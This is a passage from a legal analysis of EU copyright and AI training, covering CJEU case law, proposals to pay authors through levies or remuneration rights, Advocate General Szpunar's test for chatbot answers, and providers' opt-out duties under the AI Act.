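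The Court also objected to the rules for leaving the scheme. After the six-month objection period, an author could withdraw only by acting jointly with her print publisher or by proving that she alone held the digital rights. The Court held that she must be able to withdraw without the publisher's agreement and without having to provide that proof.

According to *The Ruling of the Court of Justice in Soulier Revisited*, France's Council of State annulled only the scheme's rules on objection and withdrawal in 2017 and left existing contracts intact. In the article's analysis, a state may still impose collective management on authors if an exception already removes the need for consent, as with private copying, or if each author is informed individually, which a state could hardly do for everyone whose work is in a training set.

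*Meta Platforms Ireland* concerned Italy's version of the press publishers' right. Italy gave publishers a claim to "fair compensation" from online services and put its communications regulator, AGCOM, in charge of the scheme. Services had to negotiate and supply the data needed to calculate the payment, and they could not make publishers' content less visible in search results during the talks. If the talks failed, AGCOM determined the amount. Meta challenged AGCOM's criteria before a court in Lazio. *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy* explains that the court doubted whether Italy could go so far beyond a right that the CDSM Directive had fully harmonised.

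The Court of Justice ruled on 12 May 2026 that, under certain conditions, Italy could require services to pay press publishers. Its press release, *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), explains that the payment must be the price of an authorisation, which the publisher may refuse or give for free. A service that does not use press publications owes nothing. The Court left the Italian judges to check whether Italy's law meets these conditions.

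*The meek shall inherit the earth* compares the Italian scheme to a residual remuneration right, which adds a claim to payment and leaves the exclusive right intact, although the name "fair compensation" suggests a paid exception. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Meta v. AGCOM* likewise interprets the judgment as allowing national schemes only if the publisher's right stays exclusive.

The Court also upheld the duties to negotiate and supply data. They restrict a company's freedom to conduct a business, but the Court found that the restriction appeared justified, because only the services know what they earn from press publications, and publishers bargain from a weaker position without that information. The same reasoning would apply to AI training, since a newspaper cannot see how much its archive contributes to a developer's sales. But a member state might not be able to use the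 press publishers' right to impose these duties for training. If Advocate General Szpunar is right that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, an Italian-style scheme could cover chatbots that retrieve articles but not the training of the model behind them.

Szpunar's opinion of 19 November 2026 in *Streamz* deals with authors and performers who have already signed their rights away. Belgium gave them a right to payment from streaming services and video platforms. They cannot waive or transfer this right, and collecting societies exercise it for them. The companies challenging the law include the big record labels and subsidiaries of Google, Spotify and Meta. According to the Court's press release, Szpunar thinks that EU law in principle allows a state to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to receive payment for it.

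He would require that rightholders remain able to authorise the use for free and that no service pay twice for the same use. A video platform would owe nothing for content it has no permission to show, because the law already requires it to block that content. He would also require that the scheme not prevent collecting societies from granting licences that cover several countries.

A similar right for AI would help a novelist whose publisher licenses her books for training. The developer would pay the publisher, and would also pay her a share through a collecting society. Without this right, she depends on her contract with the publisher, which she may have signed years before anyone trained a chatbot. But the publisher could still refuse to license the books, so the right would supplement consent rather than replace it.

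### What the EU legislature may do

Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, draws a broad conclusion from *Meta Platforms Ireland*. She argues that because exclusive rights must stay exclusive, proposals to allow AI training without consent in return for payment have no legal foundation.

Rosati is right about national proposals. Spain or Poland would breach the directive if it replaced the opt-out with a right to payment. But the paragraph she quotes is about how member states transpose the directive, and the EU legislature can amend the directive itself. *Soulier and Doke* is limited in the same way, because the Court held that a state's cultural aims could not justify a derogation "not provided for by the EU legislature", which suggests that the EU legislature could provide for one.

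Article 12 of the CDSM Directive now lets member states allow collecting societies to license works by authors who never joined them, in areas where individual permission is impractical. Authors can opt out at any time, but the society need only publicise the scheme in general terms, without informing each author individually. That is much less notice than the Court had demanded of France. Spain's culture ministry drafted a scheme of this kind for AI training in 2024 but abandoned it after creators objected.

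Article 16 of the same directive allows member states to give publishers a share of the compensation owed to authors. This departs from another judgment, *Reprobel* (2015), in which the Court held that Belgium could not give publishers part of the compensation that EU law reserved for authors. Nobody has asked the Court whether Article 12 or Article 16 complies with the Charter, so the two provisions show only what the legislature thought it could do.

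The legislature must still respect the Charter and the copyright treaties, including the three-step test in the Berne Convention. Payment matters to the last step, under which an exception must not unreasonably prejudice the author. The delegates at the 1967 conference that added the test discussed photocopying in businesses, and their report suggests that a fairly large number of copies might be acceptable if the author received equitable remuneration.

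The same report indicates that payment does not remove a conflict with normal exploitation. Making a very large number of photocopies would conflict with normal exploitation whether or not anyone paid for them. A newspaper that already sells training licences could therefore argue that an exception which destroys this market fails the test, even if the newspaper receives some compensation.

The legislature could answer that most works have no individual licensing market and never will, given the transaction costs that Szpunar pointed out. It could also limit the exception to works without such a market and let other rightholders keep their veto. The second answer is safer because it does not depend on a forecast of whether licensing markets will develop.

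A court could treat a paid exception as regulation of the use of property or as deprivation of it, which is how Strowel treats compulsory licences. Under the Charter, the amount of the payment would be decisive in either case. Payment helps to make a law regulating use proportionate, as in the German schoolbook ruling, and Article 17(1) requires fair compensation for deprivation.

The best argument against replacing consent with payment is that nobody knows what fair compensation is once authors can no longer refuse. A licence fee reflects the lowest price the author would accept and the highest the company would pay, while a statutory rate reflects a regulator's estimate and the lobbying around it. Payment also doesn't address moral objections, such as that of the Holocaust survivor in Geiger's example. These are serious objections, but copyright law already accepts statutory rates for private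 copying. The Charter probably allows the EU to replace consent with payment for AI training, as long as the payment is reasonably related to what authors lose.

If the legislature creates a remuneration right, it will find it difficult to abolish later, even to help a struggling AI industry. Article 17(2) protected the fee for playing records in *RAAP*, and it would presumably protect a fee for training too.

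A general levy that leaves authors' existing rights alone takes nothing from them, so it raises different issues. The likely challenger is a provider that trained only on licensed works or on books whose copyright has expired. In *Padawan* (2010), the Court held that Spain could not charge the private copying levy on equipment clearly reserved for uses other than private copying, such as use by businesses. *Meta Platforms Ireland* applies a similar principle to press publications.

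The EU could avoid those judgments by creating a levy with its own legal basis. But the more a levy looks like a tax, the harder it is to adopt, because the EU's general power to harmonise the internal market does not extend to taxation, where the Council must normally act unanimously. A levy is easier to present as copyright law if authors hold the claim to payment and their collecting societies enforce it.

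### Proposals for the copyright review

The European Commission ran a consultation on copyright from 29 September to 3 November 2026. Its announcement, *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, lists AI alongside piracy of live events, scientific research, and fees for performers and record producers. The Commission has not yet published a draft. KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026) reports that the Commission's work programme schedules a package for the second quarter of 2027 that includes copyright.

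Parliament voted for a resolution on AI and copyright on 10 March 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission. The text the legal affairs committee put to the vote, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), clearly favours consent. It calls for voluntary collective licences in each sector and for rightholders to remain free to decide whether to license and at what price.

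The committee opposed a global licence for AI training in exchange for a flat-rate payment, a position that would rule out most levies that replace the opt-out. But it asked the Commission to examine immediate payment for past uses, which rightholders can no longer refuse. It also wanted to restore "the absolute right of creators" to ensure their bargaining power, though this is a political aim, since the Charter does not make copyright absolute.

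The committee suggested that collecting societies could be presumed to act for press publishers and journalists who had not chosen individual licences. *Soulier and Doke* would make it difficult for a single member state to introduce this presumption, but the EU could authorise it, as it did in Article 12 of the CDSM Directive.

Germany has organised a group of governments that want new legislation. They want adequate pay for creators, more transparency about training data and better enforcement, while AI companies keep lawful access to protected works. Euronews' *'Time for action'* (2026) reported on 17 November that the group consisted of Germany and ten other states. By 20 November, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026), fourteen states had joined Germany, including France, Poland and Spain. That makes fifteen, the smallest number of states that can pass an ordinary EU law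 in the Council, provided they also represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. But it is easier to agree that creators deserve payment than to agree on whether they may refuse to let AI companies use their works.

The German government made a more specific proposal in its response to the consultation. According to KIberblick, which relies on a report by the news agency dpa, providers would pay for generating content that competes with human work, and collecting societies would distribute the money. Only rightholders who release their works for training free of charge would get a share. Those who object would negotiate their own licences. The government also wants to make objecting easier and compliance with objections verifiable.

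Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig had explained the reasoning on 9 November. An author who sues over training has to prove that her work was in the training set, which she can usually do only if the output resembles it. Hubig therefore wants providers to pay even if no work is recognisable in the output. Collecting societies had already suggested something similar, and KIberblick notes that they would gain a new source of income to administer. The government itself warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available in Europe.

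This proposal fits easily with Article 17(2), since rightsholders can still refuse. The illustrator gains, because today she gets nothing if she fails to opt out. In practice, though, the payment is for not opting out, which makes it a little odd as compensation for competition. An illustrator who refuses to let companies train on her drawings loses clients to AI images just as quickly as one who agrees, but she gets no share of the money.

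The definition of competing content is also unclear. An advertising text seems to qualify, but KIberblick doubts that computer code or a list of software tests would. Many businesses use chatbots mainly for such work, so the definition could determine most of the revenue.

Open Future, a think tank that works on digital commons, proposes replacing the opt-out for publicly available works with a payment. Its paper *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licensing benefits the largest developers and the largest rightholders and leaves out everyone else. Under the plan, companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access into a single EU fund. In return, they could train on publicly available content even if rightholders had reserved their rights under Article 4.

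Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt until somebody supplied the model commercially, which closes the main loophole in an exemption for open models. A single EU fund would also avoid the fragmentation between countries that worried Szpunar in *Streamz*. Under Open Future's proposal, rightholders could not waive their claim to payment. That would conflict with Szpunar's condition that they can authorise a use for free, but the condition belongs to a system of consent, which this plan would replace.

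Rightholders could still keep works out of training by putting them behind a paywall or another access control, and could license those works separately. For a newspaper with subscribers, this is nearly as good as an opt-out. The publisher Like Company, which has no paywall and relies on advertising, would have to give up readers to refuse. The freelance illustrator could not refuse when a client displays her work openly. Of these proposals, this one would test the Charter most directly.

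Mistral, the French AI company, called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future presents its plan as a follow-up to that call and consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Mistral's willingness to pay may suggest that legal certainty is worth the cost. The levy would also apply to its larger American competitors, which may also explain its support.

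Two academic proposals would require payment for different reasons. In *The Forgotten Creator* (2024), Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia propose a statutory right to remuneration when works are used to train commercial machine learning systems. This would put into law the right to be paid that Geiger derives from human rights. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, proposed an AI levy in 2023 because generative systems can replace human authors in the market. He suggested that collecting societies could use the money for social and cultural funds that support authors.

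Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, gives another reason for society to care about authors. Machines do not experience social, political or economic conditions as people do, so he doubts that their recombinations of existing forms can prompt improvements in society as human art can. This justifies supporting artists in general, including those whose work never entered a training set. A levy of the kind he proposes would not by itself justify removing the opt-out, because a novelist whose books trained the model might receive nothing from a fund that awards grants to young poets.

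### What one author would receive

The figures in this example are invented, but the steps broadly follow Open Future's plan. A provider earns €5 billion a year in the EU from access to its models and pays 2 per cent of that income, or €100 million, into the fund. One fifth goes to libraries, archives and other institutions that look after public content. The remaining €80 million goes to collecting societies, which keep 10 per cent for administration, so rightholders share €72 million.

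Suppose that they claim for 60 million texts averaging 1,000 words. If every text counts equally, each earns €1.20. If the societies pay by length, each text earns €1.20 per thousand words, which makes a large difference to authors whose texts are much longer or shorter than average.

| Author | Works | Paid per text | Paid by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 5 novels of 100,000 words | €6 | €600 |
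| Local reporter | 2,000 articles of 400 words | €2,400 | €960 |
| Poet | 300 poems of 150 words | €360 | €54 |

These are annual payments from one provider, before any share for the publisher. If payment were based on length, ten providers of the same size would pay the novelist €6,000, a useful addition to a writer's income. Doubling the rate would double her payment, but counting words instead of texts multiplies it by a hundred. If a legislature debated only the rate, it would leave the more important decision, whether to count texts or words, to collecting societies.

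The number of claims matters as much. Developers train on billions of pages, and almost everyone who has written a blog post or a long forum comment holds copyright in it. If 6 billion texts of the same average length qualified and payment were based on length, the novelist would receive €6 from each provider. The societies would probably set a minimum payment to limit administrative costs, and then most people would receive nothing.

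A small payment can still be fair. If a blog post makes up a tiny part of the training data and nobody would have bought a licence for it, its author has probably lost very little. A court would be more likely to examine the total that providers pay and how it is distributed than any one author's share.

In doing so, it should count only the money that benefits rightholders. In a 2013 case between Amazon and the Austrian collecting society Austro-Mechana, the Court of Justice accepted that half of a private copying levy could go to social and cultural institutions if they actually benefited the people entitled to compensation. The €20 million that libraries and archives receive in the example does not compensate the novelist for losing her veto.

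The newspaper has a stronger complaint. If its archive contains 100,000 articles of 500 words, it would receive €60,000 a year from the provider. If it now sells the same provider a licence for €500,000, the levy would replace only 12 per cent of that fee. The legislature would then find it difficult to show that the remaining pay reflects the economic value of the use, which was the question the Court asked in *DADA Music*. Payments from other providers that never bought a licence might make up the difference, but the newspaper would be relying on companies it has never dealt with.

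The legislature could let the newspaper opt out and keep its licence, as Germany proposes. The provider would then pay both the licence fee and the levy, so the law should let it deduct at least part of the fee from the levy. But each deduction would shrink the fund for the novelist and the illustrator, and the newspapers and publishers with the most valuable archives would be the most likely to opt out.

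## How much room courts have to balance competing rights

While the EU legislature considers payment schemes, courts have to settle disputes under existing law. When an author's property right conflicts with the rights of AI companies or their users, the Court of Justice tells judges to strike a fair balance. In copyright, this gives judges much less freedom than deciding each case on its merits would.

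### Fair balance in piracy cases

The standard entered EU copyright law with *Promusicae* (2008). An association of Spanish music producers knew the internet addresses of people sharing songs through the program KaZaA and asked the telephone company Telefónica for their names. Telefónica refused because Spanish law let it hand over such data only for criminal investigations, public security or national defence. The Court held that EU law allowed Spain to make Telefónica identify its customers in a civil case but did not require it to. Either way, Spain had to interpret the EU directives in a way that struck a fair balance between the producers' property and the customers' privacy, and its judges had to avoid any interpretation that conflicted with fundamental rights.

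In *Scarlet Extended*, the only acceptable outcome was to refuse the filter that the Belgian society SABAM wanted. Paying for the filter would have interfered with the internet provider's freedom to conduct a business. The filter would also have examined customers' data, and it might have blocked lawful files because software cannot always tell them from pirated ones. SABAM's property right could not justify all of this.

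The Court accepted a narrower measure in *UPC Telekabel* (2014). Two film companies wanted the Austrian provider UPC to block kino.to, a site that offered films without permission. An Austrian court ordered UPC to prevent access without specifying how. The Court approved such an order because UPC could choose a method that suited its resources and avoid a fine by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps. The block had to at least make illegal access difficult and seriously discourage people from trying. It also could not needlessly cut users off from lawful information, and users had to be able to challenge it in court.

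In *Bastei Lübbe* (2018), the Court favoured the rightholder. A German publisher had traced an illegally shared audiobook to Michael Strotzer's internet connection. He denied sharing it and said his parents also used the connection. As the Munich court understood German case law, this defeated the claim, and the protection of family life meant that he did not have to say when or how his parents had used the connection. The Court objected that this gave relatives almost absolute protection and made it impossible for the publisher to prove its case. Germany could keep the rule only if the publisher had another effective remedy, such as holding the owner of the connection liable.

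Judges in these cases used fair balance to choose between readings of a directive, to set the terms of an injunction and to reject a national rule on evidence. Nobody argued that fundamental rights made the file-sharing itself lawful.

### The closed list of exceptions

The Court ruled on that argument in three German cases on 29 July 2019. *Funke Medien* concerned the newspaper that published leaked army reports on Afghanistan. Assuming that copyright protected the reports, the German judges asked whether freedom of the press could justify publishing them even if no exception in the InfoSoc Directive applied.

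In *Funke Medien NRW* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts cannot rely on fundamental rights to create copyright exceptions beyond those listed in the 2001 Copyright Directive. In the Court's view, the directive already contains the means of balancing the rights, since it gives authors exclusive rights and sets exceptions to them. If each member state could add its own exceptions, the law would differ from country to country, which would damage legal certainty and the internal market that the directive was meant to protect.

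Judges still have some freedom within the list. The exceptions for quotation and for reporting current events use flexible phrases such as "fair practice", which the Court accepted leave member states significant discretion. Where EU law leaves this discretion, national judges may also apply their own constitution, as long as they respect the Charter's level of protection. They must interpret each exception so that it remains effective. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Funke Medien NRW GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights gives special weight to political speech. The Court of Justice thought that the exception for news reporting might therefore cover the Afghanistan papers.

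*Spiegel Online* shows how generous such a reading can be. In the 1980s the German politician Volker Beck wrote a text about the criminal law on sexual offences against minors. He later claimed that the editor of the book it appeared in had changed its meaning. In 2013 he put both versions on his website, with a notice on every page that he no longer held these views. The news site Spiegel Online let readers download both versions without the notices, so that they could judge his claim. The Court repeated that there are no exceptions outside the list. But it also held that Germany could not require news outlets to ask the author first, even when that was reasonably possible, and that a link to a downloadable file could count as a quotation.

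In April 2020 the German Federal Court of Justice ruled for both publishers under the news-reporting exception, so neither needed an exception from outside the list.

The third dispute, *Pelham*, concerned two seconds of a Kraftwerk track that the producer Moses Pelham had looped in a song. The Court used the freedom of the arts to interpret the exclusive right itself. A musician who changes a sample until listeners can no longer recognise it does not reproduce the recording, so she needs no exception. The Court also held that Germany's general provision on "free use" of existing works, under which judges had developed their own tests for creative borrowing, was incompatible with the directive. Germany repealed the provision in 2021.

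### An AI company before a European judge

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon copies a regional newspaper's archive to train a free tool that warns readers about false medical claims. The newspaper has validly opted out of text and data mining, but it has never sold a training licence and has no plans to sell one. A US judge applying fair use could weigh the tool's public benefit against the newspaper's small loss, and might well decide for the start-up.

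The Portuguese judge has to find an exception that covers the copying. The general text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive does not apply because of the opt-out, and the start-up is not a research organisation under Article 3. The InfoSoc Directive's exception for temporary copies does not cover a dataset that the start-up keeps for months. Its exceptions for quotation, news reporting and parody do not apply either, because the start-up does none of these things. So the copying infringes copyright, even if the judge thinks it did more good than harm.

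The Charter can help the start-up where the law's wording is open to interpretation. For example, the judge could consider freedom of expression in deciding whether the newspaper had reserved its rights "in an appropriate manner". But if it plainly had, the judge could not disregard the reservation through interpretation.

The judge has more freedom over the remedy. The directive on enforcing intellectual property rights requires remedies to be proportionate. It also allows member states to let courts order payment instead of an injunction, but only if the infringer acted unintentionally and without negligence and the injunction would cause the infringer disproportionate harm. This is a little like fair use, because a judge can consider the consequences of stopping the tool. But the start-up still has to pay, and a company that knowingly ignored an opt-out could hardly claim to have acted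 unintentionally.

The start-up could also argue that the opt-out itself breaches the freedoms of expression and research. Only the Court of Justice could decide that, and it would have to review a balance the legislature had already struck.

### When the legislature has already struck the balance

The Court reviewed such a balance in *Poland v Parliament* (2022). Poland challenged Article 17 of the CDSM Directive, which is unrelated to Article 17 of the Charter. The provision makes platforms such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to license the works and to keep unlicensed ones off the site. Poland argued that this forces platforms to filter everything their users post, and so violates freedom of expression.

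The Court agreed with Poland that platforms had no valid alternative to automatic recognition tools for meeting these duties, as IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes. The law therefore limited freedom of expression and had to pass the Article 52(1) test. The Court added that safeguards matter even more when the interference is automated.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court dismissed Poland's action because the copyright directive had enough safeguards to make platforms' duty to try to block unlawful uploads compatible with freedom of expression. Under the directive, platforms' efforts must not block lawful uploads, and users have a right to post quotations, parodies and pastiches. Rightholders must supply the information that identifies their works,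 and users can complain about wrongful removals. The Court also held that the law cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to assess the content itself to know whether it was unlawful.

The Court could do much the same if an illustrator challenged Article 4 for protecting her property too weakly. It could uphold the exception but hold that an opt-out must be workable for people who do not control the websites where their pictures appear. The words "in an appropriate manner" allow this reading. But the Court could not add a right to payment by interpretation, because Article 4 does not mention payment. It would have to uphold the exception without that right or declare it invalid.

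The judgment could also protect chatbot users. If the law makes AI providers stop their models from repeating protected texts, they will probably use filters, and a crude filter would also block a short quotation from a politician's memoir. *Scarlet Extended* and *Poland v Parliament* suggest that judges should not require filters that cannot distinguish such a quotation from unlawful copying.

### Pastiche after Pelham II

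When Germany repealed its provision on free use, it introduced the InfoSoc Directive's exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. Pelham then argued that his song was a pastiche of Kraftwerk's. Some lawyers hoped that the pastiche exception would become a European substitute for fair use, covering almost any creative borrowing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this idea on 14 April 2026, in a judgment known as *Pelham II*. According to its press release, *Pelham (Concept of ‘pastiche’)* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and uses some of the work's protected elements to engage with it in an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Concealed imitation and plagiarism do not qualify.

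The artist's intentions do not matter, as long as somebody who knows the original can recognise the pastiche. The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether the song qualifies. They had already noted a lower court's finding that the song engages artistically with the Kraftwerk track.

The definition cannot cover AI training, because nobody can recognise a dialogue with a photograph stored in a dataset, but it could cover some outputs. If a user asks an image model to draw a famous comic character as an exhausted tax inspector, the picture may use protected features of the character to make an obvious joke. If the user wants the same character for the cover of her own children's book, there is probably no dialogue, only a free illustration. The objective test helps the first user because it does not depend on intent. It is less clear whether a picture that a machine made from a one-line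 prompt is a "creation".

An imitation that takes only an artist's general style does not need the pastiche exception. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) points out that the Court did not specifically address style, but noted that the exception concerns only protected elements.

IPKat also calls the judgment a patchwork of the Court's earlier standards that lawyers on every side will be able to quote. The Court required a fair balance but did not explicitly consider the three-step test. It also referred to users' "rights", and if users have rights rather than just defences, judges have less reason to read exceptions narrowly. The outcome was still cautious, because the Court used fair balance both to protect artistic borrowing and to explain why pastiche must have limits.

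### When a chatbot's answer infringes

The Court of Justice has not yet applied fair balance to AI, but Advocate General Szpunar did so in his opinion in *Like Company*, the case involving the Hungarian news site and Google's Gemini. The site relies on the press publishers' right, which does not cover links, single words or very short extracts.

Szpunar (2026) warns in his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that intellectual property law can address only a small part of what AI will change. His test for chatbot answers is correspondingly modest. A chatbot that gets around a paywall infringes regardless of what it answers, while one that reads an open page infringes only if its answer replaces the article by reusing its expression.

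The table applies this test to four answers about the same news article.

| How the chatbot reached the article | What the answer contains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Open website | The facts, told in a new way | No infringement |
| Open website | One short phrase from the article | No infringement |
| Open website | A paraphrase that follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that it replaces it | Infringement |
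| By getting around a paywall | The facts, told in a new way | Infringement |

Rijo stresses that, in Szpunar's view, the publisher's right can still cover an answer that paraphrases an article. But Bonadio and his co-authors had argued before the opinion that the right does not cover summaries that paraphrase an article within very short extracts. The two positions can be reconciled for a two-sentence answer but not for a long one that retells the article point by point.

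The test is weakest on the economics of news. An answer that gives only the facts can replace an article as completely as a close paraphrase, since somebody who wants to know who won a football match does not care about the reporter's prose. Like Company depends on advertising and loses the reader's visit in both cases. Szpunar replies that the right protects the investment in a publication without giving its publisher a monopoly on the news. But much of that investment goes into finding things out, and the test lets a chatbot use the findings freely. A stronger right would create a worse problem, because the first newspaper to report a scandal could stop others from repeating it.

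Szpunar also considers who is responsible, since a chatbot answers only when prompted. According to the Court of Justice's press release on his opinion, *Like Company* (2026), he would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. This resembles the standard the Court set for video platforms in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). Bonadio and his co-authors would make individual users responsible instead. Like Company's example partly supports this, because the user named the website and asked for a summary of one article. But the user did not decide how closely the summary would follow the original, and somebody who asks a general question about the news may not know which article the chatbot used.

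Google would probably win on the facts of this dispute, because Szpunar thought that Gemini's answer did not meet the test and that Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) nevertheless presented his opinion as bad news for the company.

### Criticism of the opinion

Szpunar derived his test by interpreting the press publishers' right, then confirmed it by concluding that the result ensures a fair balance. On his reading, publishers can block scraping and sue over answers in which their articles are recognisable, while everyone remains free to repeat the news. He reasoned that chatbots need press articles to answer questions about current events, so publishers who can withhold those articles are in "a strong bargaining position".

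Schrepel thinks that this last step is wrong. In economics, a party's bargaining strength depends on what happens to it if there is no deal. Because Google's search engine and Gemini share bots, a publisher that blocks them risks losing most of its readers, whereas Gemini can use another publisher's report. Szpunar himself mentions the shared bots a few paragraphs earlier, as a reason why leaving a website open does not amount to consent. Schrepel argues that the same fact undermines the claim about bargaining strength.

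Since 2020, the European Commission and competition authorities in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom have examined dealings between publishers and Google. Schrepel found that the opinion cites none of them. It also does not mention the Commission's investigation into the same conduct, opened eleven months earlier.

His criticism weakens the claim of fair balance more than it weakens the test. A chatbot that copies an article's expression can infringe the publisher's right whatever the publisher's bargaining power. But if publishers cannot realistically refuse, their right protects them less than Szpunar assumes, and the balance favours Google. A copyright judge has few ways to correct this, but a competition authority could order Google to let publishers refuse chatbots without losing their place in search results. The Italian scheme for press publishers already has a similar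 rule that applies during negotiations.

At the hearing in March, Szpunar asked whether a court should look at the whole chain of events, from training to the chatbot's answer, to decide where the damage occurred. Google's lawyers replied that copying and making available are different rights, and that judges must analyse each act separately. Guadamuz (2026) criticised Szpunar's suggestion in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*.

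Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex and one of Bonadio's co-authors, agrees with Google. Szpunar had compared AI to a book that somebody copies illegally in one country and sells in another. Guadamuz objects that training produces a model, which in his view does not contain copies of the works. He compares AI instead to a person who reads a copy in one country and summarises it from memory in another. He fears that if courts merged training and use, they could treat any use of a model as an infringement because of how it was trained, even if the answer copied nothing.

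The opinion largely avoids this danger, because Szpunar analysed training and retrieval separately and advised the Court to rule only on retrieval. Guadamuz's claim that models contain no copies is harder to defend after the Munich judgments on song lyrics, but his argument for separating the stages does not depend on it. A chatbot that looks up today's news can infringe a publisher's right even if its developer trained it only on licensed books.

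### Whether fundamental rights should be an outer limit

Communia, an association that campaigns for a larger public domain, wants courts to apply fundamental rights directly as an outer limit on copyright. A judge could then refuse to enforce copyright against a use that deserved protection, even if none of the exceptions listed in the InfoSoc Directive covered it. Supporters can point out that the list dates from 2001 and that most of its exceptions are optional, so a defence available in one member state may be missing in another.

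The digital-rights network EDRi warned in *CJEU* (2019) that, after *Funke Medien*, copyright could be used to censor public documents. Szpunar, who was also the Advocate General in that case, had advised the Court that a state should not be able to use copyright to stop the publication of its confidential documents in a debate of public interest. The Court instead relied on the existing exceptions.

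The European Court of Human Rights already treats freedom of expression as a limit on copyright that comes from outside copyright law. In *Ashby Donald* (2013), French courts had fined three photographers for putting pictures of Paris fashion shows online without the fashion houses' permission. The European Court accepted that the convictions interfered with freedom of expression and therefore had to be justified under the Convention. The photographers lost because their speech was commercial and France had wide discretion.

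The Court of Justice's main argument against outer limits was that national exceptions would divide the internal market. That is a reason for a German court not to invent its own exception, but it doesn't rule out one created by the Court of Justice, whose rulings apply in all 27 member states.

Legal certainty is a better reason for the closed list. A publisher or developer can read the exceptions before it acts, but it can only guess which other uses a court will later decide to protect. The existing rules also leave some uncertainty. Kraftwerk's dispute over two seconds of music has lasted more than twenty years, and much of that time has been spent on what those rules mean. But an outer limit would add another argument to every such case without removing any of the existing ones. It would also move decisions from elected legislators to judges, which is Peukert's objection to balancing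 in general.

The Court has hinted at a solution that would need no outer limit. In *Funke Medien*, it said that member states "may, or even must" adopt the directive's exceptions. If freedom of expression obliges every state to adopt the exceptions for quotation and news reporting, a journalist's defence would no longer depend on which member state she works in. This would not help with uses that nobody foresaw in 2001, which are the ones for which an outer limit would matter.

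AI companies would probably be among the first to rely on an outer limit, because they have the money to litigate and their use is not on the 2001 list. Their claim would be weaker than the newspaper's in *Funke Medien*. The newspaper could not inform the public about those reports without publishing them, whereas a developer can often license texts, use works whose copyright has expired or train on pages whose owners have not opted out. The legislature also adopted specific rules on mining in 2019, so a judge who allowed training on works with a valid opt-out would be overruling Parliament and the Council, while one who let a newspaper publish a leaked government report would more likely be deciding a question that the legislature had not addressed.

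## The duty to respect opt-outs and models trained abroad

The Lisbon start-up that ignored a newspaper's opt-out infringed Portuguese copyright because it made its copies in Portugal. If it had made every copy on rented computers in Virginia, the newspaper could hardly have relied on Portuguese law. Many of the largest AI models come from companies outside the EU, so European authors' opt-outs could work against few of the developers they want to refuse. The AI Act tries to close this gap by regulating the sale of models as well as the copying.

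### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must identify and comply with opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where it helps. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are also bound by it, although the Act exempts them from some of its documentation duties.

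The Act does not spell out what the policy should contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the copyright chapter, a signatory promises to:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and follow it for every general-purpose model it places on the EU market;
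- respect paywalls and other technical protection when it crawls the web, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- use crawlers that obey robots.txt, and respect other established machine-readable signals;
- take proportionate technical steps to stop its models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in its terms;
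- name a contact person and let rightholders submit complaints.

The crawling promises cover crawlers that the signatory runs or that others run on its behalf. An earlier draft also asked companies to find out whether datasets they obtained from third parties had been collected in compliance with robots.txt, but the final version does not. The final version only encourages companies with a search engine to make sure that opting out of training does not harm a website's place in search results.

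Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Both companies must still comply with Article 53(1)(c), but they have to show that they do so in some other way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, order a provider to comply, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

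Under the Act's preamble, the AI Office should monitor whether providers have met their copyright duties without checking the training data work by work. It could therefore act against a company that has no copyright policy or whose crawlers routinely ignore robots.txt, but it would not decide whether the company copied a particular novel. Companies that build on a model have a right under the Act to complain to the AI Office, but authors do not. In an opinion on generative AI, the European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, asked for clarity on how enforcement under the AI Act differs from enforcement under the CDSM Directive.

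### Why copyright stops at the border

An author owns a separate copyright in each country, which covers only acts in that country. EU directives have made the member states' copyright laws more alike but have not extended them beyond the EU. A European court hearing an infringement claim applies the law of the country for which the author seeks protection. A Hungarian publisher can therefore invoke Hungarian law against copying in Hungary, but would need American law against copying in Virginia, where the developer could plead fair use.

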